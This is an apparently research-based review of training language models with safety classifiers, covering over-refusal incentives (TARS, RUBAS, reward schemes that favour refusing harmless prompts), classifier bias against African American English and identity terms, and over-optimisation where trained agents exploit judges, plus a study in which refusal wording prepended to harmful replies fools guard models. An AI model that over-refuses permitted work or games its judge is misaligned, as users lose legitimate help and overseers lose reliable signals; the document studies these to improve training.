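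| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled test is more informative than the comparison of o3 with GPT-5, since those models differ in many other ways. It shows that safe-completions made the model more helpful without making it less safe, at least on illegal activity. It doesn't show that multiplying is better than adding, because it compared safe-completions with refusal training rather than with a summed reward, and the example answers and the reward changed together.

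### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

It is also possible to leave the safety reward alone and change the mix of prompts. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, call their version TARS. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason before it answers, using different rewards for different prompts:

- For a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − m, where m is the highest score that OpenAI's Moderation API gives the answer in any category, such as hate, harassment or violence. If m is below 0.1, the reward is 1.
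- For a harmless prompt, the reward is σ(g), where g is the score from a model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

Either reward is multiplied by 1 if the reply has the right format for reasoning and by 0 if it doesn't.

The threshold of 0.1 was meant to give the model more freedom to explore. It also means that a refusal scoring 0.001 has no advantage over a careful answer scoring 0.08. In the sum above, a threshold like this would remove the penalty on the helpful and safe reply, so it would rank first even at λ = 20.

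In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained the TARS model with only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward soon stopped rising, the replies became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless prompts too. The guard-only Qwen model also trained only on harmful prompts but kept most of its general ability. The TARS model may have been easier to damage because it was smaller and had only just learned to reason.

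Mixing harmless prompts into the training data kept the agent from refusing everything, because refusing a harmless prompt receives little reward. Adding prompts from OR-Bench, which look harmful but aren't, lowered refusals further without making the model less safe. Kim and colleagues also varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer but also made it refuse more, so changing the share has much the same effect as changing the penalty weight.

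At the same level of safety, TARS refused less than models trained on the same prompts by imitation, DPO, or reinforcement learning without reasoning. The models faced four automated attacks that try to extract harmful answers. Against the PAIR attack, TARS gave a safe answer 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained by imitation, counting only replies with properly formatted reasoning.

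The separate rewards may matter less than the mix of prompts. Kim and colleagues also tried using the preference model's score for harmful prompts, and the balance of safety and refusals was close to that of TARS. Splitting the rewards mainly offered a wider range of settings to choose from.

TARS doesn't use the Moderation API to score replies to harmless prompts, which leaves a gap in preventing hate speech. Only the preference model could discourage a hateful answer to an innocent question, yet early chatbots often gave such answers. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) closes the gap by scoring every reply for safety, usefulness and honesty. For harmless prompts, the reward includes the minimum of these scores, so a safe but useless reply can't get a high reward.

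Separate rewards also require someone to label the training prompts, and the reward values determine what the agent does when it can't tell whether a prompt is risky. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a scheme in which a refusal earns 3 on a risky prompt and −1.5 on a harmless one, while an answer earns −3 and 1.5 respectively. If the agent thinks a prompt is risky with probability p, refusing has an expected reward of 4.5p − 1.5 and answering has one of 1.5 − 4.5p, so refusing earns more on average whenever p is above one third. The scheme also favours refusal on prompts labelled ambiguous, where a refusal earns 2 and an answer 0.5. A second version changes the reward for refusing an ambiguous prompt to −0.2, which removes the incentive to refuse.

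Guard models can reward both safety and compliance. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), Qwen3Guard gives 0.5 for a safe reply to a sensitive prompt and another 1.0 for complying instead of refusing.

Kim and Kumar (2026), who also worked on TARS, argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that rewards of this kind reduce over-refusal only partly, because models often decide to refuse first and then write reasoning to justify the decision. Their method, SEAR, uses the Moderation API's score in opposite ways for the reasoning and the final answer. On harmful prompts, the reward rises when the reasoning explores harmful ideas, up to a score of 0.3, and when the final answer is harmless. This is meant to make the model work out whether a request is dangerous before it responds. Kim and Kumar report a better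 balance than TARS at the same size. The method only makes sense if users never see the reasoning, because training deliberately makes it more harmful.

### Agents that use tools

A refusal is only one way of doing nothing. An agent that can search the web or delete files can also avoid risk by never using its tools. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained such agents with a reward that is a weighted average of four scores:

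reward = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The scores rᵢ cover four dimensions: choosing tools safely, giving them safe inputs, replying safely and being helpful. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how many items the agent satisfies on a checklist written for that task. The weights wᵢ depend on whether the task is harmful, sensitive or harmless. Because the weighted scores are added together, helpfulness could make up for some harm, but an agent that breaks certain strict rules gets a penalty score for the whole dimension.

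For comparison, they trained the same agents with Qwen3Guard's verdict as the reward: 1 for safe, −1 for unsafe, and −0.5 if the agent never finished. In the next table, risk is the average across four safety tests, which include malicious requests and instructions hidden in a tool's output. Tool use is the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks that require calling a function.

| Model | Training | Risk | Tool use |
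|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Guard model | 26.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Guard model | 27.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | RUBAS | 24.8% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Guard model | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0% |

On the two Qwen models, using the guard's verdict alone halved the risk and lowered tool-use scores by only three to five points. RUBAS lowered the risk much further on the smaller model and slightly further on the larger one. The function-calling tasks don't look dangerous, so they don't test whether the agents began to refuse borderline requests.

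A simple rule rewarded the agent for refusing harmful requests and for using tools on harmless ones. On Qwen3-8B, it did about as well as the guard model, with a risk of 24.2%. When Loye and colleagues removed the helpfulness score from RUBAS, tool use fell by 2.1 points and safety improved slightly, so the score had been limiting how cautious the agent became.

GLM-4.7-Flash broke down under the guard model's reward, either repeating itself or no longer calling tools, and did so again in two more runs with different random seeds. It also broke down under the simple rule, so Loye and colleagues suggest that this model is more sensitive to the choice of reward. Its risk score under the guard model's reward was still lower than with RUBAS, probably because an agent can do little harm when it can't use its tools.

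## What do the classifier's mistakes teach the agent?

A classifier penalty lowers the probability of whatever the classifier flags, hateful or not. When hate is rare, most of what even a good classifier flags is harmless. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 replies and 0.65% of them are hateful, the rate that Henderson and colleagues' detector gave for HRED. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of the hateful replies and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

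| Replies | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 650 | 585 |
| Harmless | 99,350 | 1,987 |

Only 585 of the 2,572 flagged replies, about 23%, are hateful, so more than three quarters of the penalties fall on harmless replies. The classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of harmless replies if half of the flagged replies were to be hateful.

The damage from these penalties depends on which harmless replies the classifier flags. If it wrongly flagged 2% of every kind of harmless reply, the penalty would reduce every kind by the same proportion, and the mix of things the agent says would hardly change. But if 5% of the harmless replies mention a minority group, and the classifier wrongly flags 21% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is still 2%. A penalty strong enough to remove every flagged reply would then remove about a fifth of the harmless replies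 that mention the group and only 1% of the other harmless replies.

### How dialect and identity become signs of toxicity

Real classifiers make clustered mistakes of this kind. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the evidence on African American English (AAE). In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in AAE offensive as other tweets. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the labelling was partly at fault. The same year, Davidson, who had built the 2017 detector, and two colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in AAE than in Standard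 American English.

Names of groups cause a similar problem. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" turn up in toxic examples more often than in ordinary ones. A classifier can then learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

Annotators' own views also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and those with more conservative attitudes rated AAE as more toxic. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would tend to penalise the way many Black people talk and miss abuse directed at them.

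### What detoxification did to dialect and identity

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on a language model. The paper tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic comments (DAPT), two ways of steering the model as it writes (PPLM and GeDi), and filtering, which draws ten continuations and keeps the one a classifier scores as least toxic. None of these methods trains the model with a classifier penalty, but all four depend on the same labelled website comments.

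The researchers then measured perplexity, or how badly the model predicts human-written text. They used non-toxic tweets in AAE and equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English (WAE), so that the dialect changed but the meaning stayed roughly the same. They also used a set of non-toxic tweets containing identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

PPLM raised perplexity to 2.1 times its original level on the WAE tweets and 4.3 times on the tweets with identity terms. Stronger detoxification widened the gaps. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE, and with a strong GeDi setting the ratio approached 400. That is an extreme case, but the ratio rose with detoxification strength for every method tested this way.

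Crowd workers noticed the difference too. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked the workers to compare the continuations with the original GPT-2's. All four methods made the text less toxic, but they also made it worse, especially after AAE prompts, where all of them tended to change the subject. Workers judged GeDi's continuation to be the more on-topic one only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts.

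Some of the damage may come from training on website comments and testing on tweets. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference between groups to the labels, and expect similar bias from other methods that use such data. A classifier penalty is one of those methods. They also warn that people who speak AAE might have to switch dialects to get good answers. Their example of an agent that avoids a subject is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot released after Tay. Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

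Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study at DeepMind, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, filtered its output with a separate classifier, and tried PPLM. The strictest data filter kept 22% of the documents. That filter and the output filter together lowered the probability of toxic output on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

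To check the scores, the researchers had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. Average human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the text did become less toxic. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the disagreement grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective scored as likely toxic were false positives. With the strictest data filter alone, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

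Base rates help explain this. Detoxification removes plainly toxic text first, so harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags makes up a growing share of what still scores high, as in the earlier four-class example. Once these mistakes are the majority, further training mostly pushes the model away from harmless text.

Welbl and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted text about and by different groups, using loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, but their loss rose the most. Tweets in AAE already had a higher loss than tweets in WAE, 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

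The researchers also used tweets in both dialects as prompts and compared Perspective's verdict on the continuations with people's:

| Model | Dialect of the prompt | Toxic probability, by Perspective | Average toxicity, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | AAE | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered | WAE | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Strictest data filter | AAE | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Strictest data filter | WAE | 0.14 | 0.04 |

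Perspective scored the model's text as more toxic after AAE prompts, and filtering didn't close the gap. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects. The two columns measure different things, since toxic probability counts the worst of 25 continuations and the human score averages single ones. The raters also judged only 100 continuations for each row, too few to detect a small gap. Still, a developer who relied on Perspective alone might conclude that the model needed more training on AAE prompts, which could make the loss of dialect worse.

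### Why perplexity can hide the damage

A small rise in loss doesn't prove that a model still covers a group well. Welbl and colleagues show that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss per word of an n-word text by at most −(ln ε)/n, however biased it is.

A similar limit for a classifier penalty follows from the formula for the best possible agent. Neither Z(x) nor the classifier's score can exceed 1, so

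−(1/n) log π\*(y | x) ≤ −(1/n) log π₀(y | x) + λ/(βn)

At λ/β = 4, the loss per word of a 100-word reply can rise by at most 0.04, which raises perplexity by about 4%. Yet the whole reply may become 55 times less probable relative to one that the classifier scores at 0. An agent could therefore almost stop talking about a group while its perplexity on text about that group hardly changed. Counting how often the agent mentions each group in its own replies before and after training would be more informative than measuring perplexity.

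### Does a fairer classifier solve the problem?

If biased labels cause the damage, a classifier with less bias should reduce it. Faal and colleagues designed Reinforce-Detoxify with this in mind. Their reward model learned six tasks at once from 1.8 million website comments. Two were to detect toxicity and identify its type, such as a threat or an insult. The other four were to identify the gender, religion, race and sexual orientation that a comment mentioned. Presumably they hoped that a network trained to recognise identities separately would be less likely to mistake mentions of them for toxicity.

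Compared with a classifier trained only to detect toxicity, precision rose from 0.83 to 0.89 and recall from 0.71 to 0.90. Faal and colleagues then used the new classifier to train the smallest GPT-2 and tested the model on the openings of sentences about different groups:

| Subject of the prompt | Toxic probability before | Toxic probability after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
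| Women | 0.525 | 0.022 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 0.434 | 0.020 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.018 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| European Americans | 0.374 | 0.018 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.034 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.430 | 0.020 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religion | 0.453 | 0.020 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and the gap between African and European Americans disappeared. So training on a classifier's score can make a model's text about minorities much less toxic, at least by Perspective's measure.

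The evidence that the fairer classifier made the difference is weak. Faal and colleagues didn't train a second GPT-2 on the ordinary classifier for comparison, and they report the classifiers' accuracy overall, not for each group. They also didn't test dialect or collect human ratings. A low toxicity score doesn't resolve Xu and Welbl's main concern either, because a model that changes the subject whenever a prompt mentions a minority would also score low.

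Perplexity here measures the model's own continuations. It stayed within about 9% of the original for six of the seven subjects but rose by 34% for religion. Faal and colleagues acknowledge that the religion continuations no longer resembled existing text. The original figure for religion, 71.18, is the same as the one for women, so one of them may be a copying error.

The choice of training data also made the classifier's task easier. Faal and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none did. This excluded about 396,000 comments, or 22%, that a minority of raters called toxic. When a classifier is used as a penalty, its accuracy matters most on borderline cases like these.

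Another approach is to remove information about dialect from the classifier. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) did this with adversarial training. The classifier remained useful for detecting hate speech, but its false positive rate on AAE fell by only 2.2 to 3.2 percent.

### Hate that the classifier misses

The classifier misses some kinds of hate speech, so the agent isn't penalised for them. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists sarcasm, condescension and microaggressions (small everyday slights against a group) among the forms of toxicity that are harder to label and detect than slurs.

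Other replies are harmful only because of what they answer. *Just Say No* (2021) labelled whether replies in Reddit conversations agreed with the comment before them. Of the replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed, compared with only 13% of the replies to safe ones. A plausible reason is that people who object to an offensive comment often don't reply. Chatbots learn from the replies that people do write, and all three chatbots it tested, DialoGPT, GPT-3 and Facebook's Blender, were also more likely to agree with offensive comments than with safe ones. Training a chatbot further on selected text reduced this agreement but didn't eliminate it. These chatbots predate most current safety training, so the result shows what an agent learns by imitating people, not how chatbots behave in 2026.

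A penalty could make this problem worse if its classifier scores the reply without the user's message. Suppose a user writes that Muslims are violent. The reply "I agree with you!" contains nothing hateful on its own and might score 0.02. "Muslims are no more violent than anyone else" names the group and repeats the accusation, so a classifier that is oversensitive to identity terms might score it 0.60. At λ/β = 4, training would multiply the odds of agreeing rather than objecting by about ten.

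A classifier that also reads the user's message can avoid this mistake, but only if its training labels treat agreement with hate as harmful. A developer could instead add a separate score for agreement. *Just Say No* reports that its labelled conversations can be used to train such a classifier.

### How accurate are newer detectors?

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on hate speech written by language models. The team had six models write about 34 identity groups, sometimes using prompts that bypass safety training, and three of the researchers labelled the results. Excluding refusals, the dataset had 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 that weren't hateful.

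Five of the eight detectors are shown here. The false positive rates follow from the precision and recall that Shen and colleagues report. The F1 scores average the results for hateful and other texts.

| Detector | Hateful texts caught | Other texts wrongly flagged | F1 on GPT-3.5's text | F1 on GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 80.8% | 8.5% | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI's Moderation | 89.6% | 18.6% | 0.905 | 0.658 |
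| Perspective | 86.7% | 22.0% | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 85.8% | 28.4% | 0.782 | 0.598 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 76.0% | 29.5% | 0.700 | 0.584 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the best detectors perform well, which is fair for a test in which nearly half of the texts are hateful. Hate is much rarer in training. If 0.65% of replies were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, about 6% of the replies that TweetHate flagged would be hateful, and about 3% of those that Moderation flagged. These estimates are too pessimistic for ordinary conversation, because every text in the test is about an identity group and many of the harmless ones contain profanity. They are more relevant to an agent's replies about such groups.

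The Unbiased version of Detoxify wrongly flagged slightly more texts than the Original and caught less hate. The two versions use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attempt to remove bias caused the difference. Still, a classifier called "unbiased" doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes.

Three of these detectors did much worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's. One reason is that 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Some used swear words to emphasize praise for a group, for example. Perspective wrongly flagged 54% of GPT-4's harmless texts. Shen and colleagues infer that detectors lose accuracy on newer models, but TweetHate lost hardly any, and the comparison covers only two OpenAI models, both now several generations old. A safer conclusion is that developers should test a detector on text from the agent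 they plan to train.

The detectors also performed better for some groups than for others, though not always in the same direction. On text from language models, Perspective's F1 score was 0.933 for Christians and 0.667 for gay people. On human-written text, its score was higher for gay people (0.804) than for straight people (0.757). A developer therefore can't assume a bias measured on social media posts will be the same in an agent's replies.

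Shen and colleagues removed one word at a time from 1,000 texts and measured how the classifiers' scores changed. Removing "gay" had the largest effect for Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate. This shows that the scores depend heavily on identity terms, which also appear in many harmless replies. It doesn't prove bias, because an insult may stop being hate speech once it no longer names a group.

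### What counts as hateful

Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about how to define hate speech. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Welbl and colleagues' raters reached only 0.48 when judging toxicity. The three researchers who labelled the *HATEBENCH* texts reached 0.846, but they worked from a shared definition of hate speech, and nearly three in ten of their texts were refusals, which are easy to recognise. Dan and colleagues point out that many datasets reduce such disagreement to a single label. A penalty trained on that label then treats the majority's view as correct.

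Guard models disagree in the same way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares several across datasets and finds that they follow different policies. WildGuard, for example, matches the Aegis labels well but is much too strict for a set of prompts that OpenAI labelled. An agent trained on WildGuard's classifications would presumably learn a stricter policy than OpenAI's labels imply, even if the optimisation worked perfectly.

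Qwen3Guard uses a "controversial" label to address this problem. To create it, the Qwen team trained a stricter and a more permissive model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then marked a text as controversial when the two models disagreed. The label therefore identifies texts near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe, which may not be the texts that people from different communities would argue about.

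The Qwen team reports that datasets are less consistent with each other on prompts than on replies, which helps a training penalty because the penalty scores replies. For the largest Qwen3Guard model, switching between strict and loose mode changed the F1 score by less than two points on six of the seven English reply sets. On the seventh, which comes from Safe RLHF, the score changed from 70.5 to 64.2.

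### Other languages

The choice of mode matters much more outside English. RTP-LX is a multilingual set of prompts that native speakers labelled for harms including insults and attacks on identity groups. These are F1 scores out of 100:

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
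| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |

WildGuard has the best English score in the table and by far the worst Arabic one. A multilingual agent trained on its labels might learn to avoid harmful replies in English while its harmful Arabic replies went largely unpenalised. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard's score drops by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic, presumably because it labels so much of the harmful Arabic text "controversial". A developer who leaves controversial text unpenalised may therefore remove much of the protection in some languages.

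The gaps are smaller for replies. On PolyGuard-Response, a multilingual set of replies, Qwen3Guard 8B scores 78.4 in English and 77.2 in Arabic in strict mode, and about the same in loose mode. WildGuard still falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic. But these replies cover many kinds of harm, while RTP-LX is closer to hate speech, so Qwen3Guard's similar scores in the two languages may not carry over to hateful replies.

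English and Chinese make up nearly half of Qwen3Guard's training data, and the Qwen team used machine translation to extend the material to other languages. Local speakers may not use the translated insults. In their survey, Dan and colleagues note that classifiers transferred between languages can miss slang and wrongly flag dialects, and that they are less reliable when people mix languages in one message. They also warn that detoxification may make a model's writing in less common languages more formal, generic or English-like.

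### Has anyone measured dialect bias in guard models?

Apparently, nobody has repeated the 2019 dialect tests on text guard models from 2025 or 2026. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims support for 119 languages and dialects, but its accuracy tables have only one column for English. Even *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, from October 2026, relies on the 2019 studies for its evidence on African American English (AAE).

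Research on related systems suggests that the problem persists. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on African American Language, another name for the dialect, than on White Mainstream English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. A developer who adds a helpfulness reward to prevent over-refusal could therefore penalise the dialect a second time.

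*Not Safe for All* (2026) found that dialect differences within English also cause failures in image generators' safety systems. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that training data filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language, which makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major datasets. An agent may therefore handle the dialect poorly even before anyone applies a penalty.

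In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred to continue in Standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. The experiment doesn't show whether safety training, scarce data or something else caused the preference.

Researchers could test a guard model for this bias fairly easily. They could give it pairs of harmless texts that say the same thing in two dialects, like the tweets Xu and colleagues used, and compare how often it flags the texts in each dialect.

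## What happens when the agent is trained hard against one classifier?

A classifier's error rate depends on the texts it scores. During training, the agent's replies change in response to the classifier's scores, unlike the texts in a fixed test set. The error rate on those replies can therefore rise steeply even though the classifier doesn't change.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of an agent's hateful replies, scoring them 1, and scores the rest 0. Under the formula for the best possible agent, with λ/β = 4, training makes each caught reply about 55 times less probable relative to a missed one. For every 1,000 hateful replies before training, roughly 16 caught ones and 100 missed ones remain. The number of hateful replies has fallen by 88%, but the classifier now catches only 14% of them. A developer who still assumed a recall of 90% would estimate from the 16 flagged replies that there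 were about 18 hateful ones, when there were actually about 116.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured a shift of this kind in school mathematics. Small language models wrote solutions to word problems, and a frozen judge, another language model that didn't have the answers, rewarded solutions it rated as correct. The training had no KL term. A wrong answer that the judge accepts corresponds to a hateful reply that a classifier misses. These are the results for an agent with 0.5 billion parameters and three judges from one family:

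| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Agent's accuracy before training | Agent's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

Larger judges held up better, but even the largest ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers. This agent also made no detectable gain when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the judges aren't the only reason accuracy failed to rise. This lack of gain doesn't explain the fall to 9%, though.

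### Why the agent needs no intent to deceive

In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. This looks like an ordinary mistake rather than a trick. Training rewards a good score whatever the reason for it, so the errors that remain are the ones the judge misses.

In the earlier example with hard labels, missed hate became slightly more common, but on some inputs the rise can be much larger. For example, suppose the agent responds to an input with flagged hate 90% of the time, missed hate 5% of the time and a harmless reply 5% of the time. At λ/β = 4, flagged hate falls to 14%, and the other two rise to 43% each. Most inputs rarely lead to hate, so the effect on ordinary conversation would be small. The effect is largest on hateful requests, which developers often choose as training prompts.

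Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss two mechanisms that apply here. One is noise. If a score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, the replies with the best scores are partly the ones with lucky errors. When both are normally distributed, the expected real improvement is the apparent improvement multiplied by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

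With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one but never turns it into a loss.

Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline in quality to unfamiliar text. As training continues, the agent's replies become less like the examples the scorer was trained on, and its scores become a less reliable guide to quality. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

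### Gao's curve

Over-optimisation means raising the score used in training while the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of many replies, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to judge 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these judgements, and then used PPO to train a language model on a proxy's score. Most runs had no KL term. Because the gold model could also score every reply, they could track how the two scores diverged.

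The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original agent, this curve fitted the gain in gold score:

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants for a given proxy. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the derivative is zero, and falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b). That point is e times as far from the start as the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

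A larger proxy left a unchanged and lowered b. With invented values, if a is 0.6 and b falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the peak moves from a divergence of 16 nats to 55 nats, and the best possible gain rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Making the agent larger had much less effect on over-optimisation. An agent with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

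These proxies predicted general quality, which has no obvious maximum, whereas a hate speech score can't go below 0. Once nearly every reply scores close to 0, the agent can gain little more by exploiting the classifier. Some training methods weaken this protection. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Wang used, compares several replies to the same input and divides the differences in reward by their spread. A gap between scores of 0.01 and 0.02 can then change the agent as much as a gap between 0.1 and 0.9.

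### What later work confirms and revises

Later work broadly supports the 2022 result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, in DPO and in systems that generate several replies and pick the best.

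Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of labelled data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√ min(log M, K)

The gain grows with the square root of the divergence up to a point. Beyond that, the labels don't contain enough information to support a larger gain, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would justify a limit 1.5 times as high, which would make the gain about 22% larger.

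Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, though, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. They also picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled replies, or reweighted the samples with the same exponential formula as π\*, rather than training an agent by reinforcement learning.

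Unlike the 2022 curve, Wang's results show little improvement even early in training. Across 12 combinations of agent and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that the first part of a run is safe.

### Refusal wording as a shortcut

Guard models can mistake a harmful reply for a safe one when it is worded as a refusal, and an agent trained against a guard could plausibly drift into writing such replies. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets that developers use to train guards. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and none is labeled harmful. In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are, or 0.58%. This is probably because developers often get harmless examples from chatbots with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful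 ones from chatbots without it.

A response can contain refusal wording and still be harmful, but a guard trained on such data has almost no examples of this. Feng and colleagues added refusal wording to the start of 282 harmful responses and left everything else unchanged. They counted a failure when the guard correctly flagged the original response but passed it with at least one of three additions. As a control, they also added sentences that weren't refusals.

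| Guard model | Failures with refusal wording | Failures with other added text | Failures with refusal wording after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 0.71% | 2.85% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 4.98% | 11.70% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09% | 4.61% | 0.35% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 5.67% | 8.51% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 4.96% | 0.35% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38% | 4.26% | 0.35% |
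| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 3.90% | 0.00% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% | Not attempted |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% | Not attempted |

The percentages are shares of all 282 harmful responses, including those the guard missed from the start. WildGuard originally caught only 67% of the 282, so adding refusal wording made it miss more than half of the responses it had caught. For the guards at the other end of the table, failures are nearly as common with the other added text as with refusal wording. Those guards seem slightly unstable whenever a response changes, and only a little more vulnerable to refusals.

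WildGuard and the two GuardReasoner models were trained on the audited datasets. The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2, whose developers added 5,200 safe responses that variously explain a danger, offer another kind of help or refuse outright. This is consistent with the data causing the shortcut, but the guards also differ in size, design and origin. Retraining one guard separately on each kind of data would be a cleaner test.

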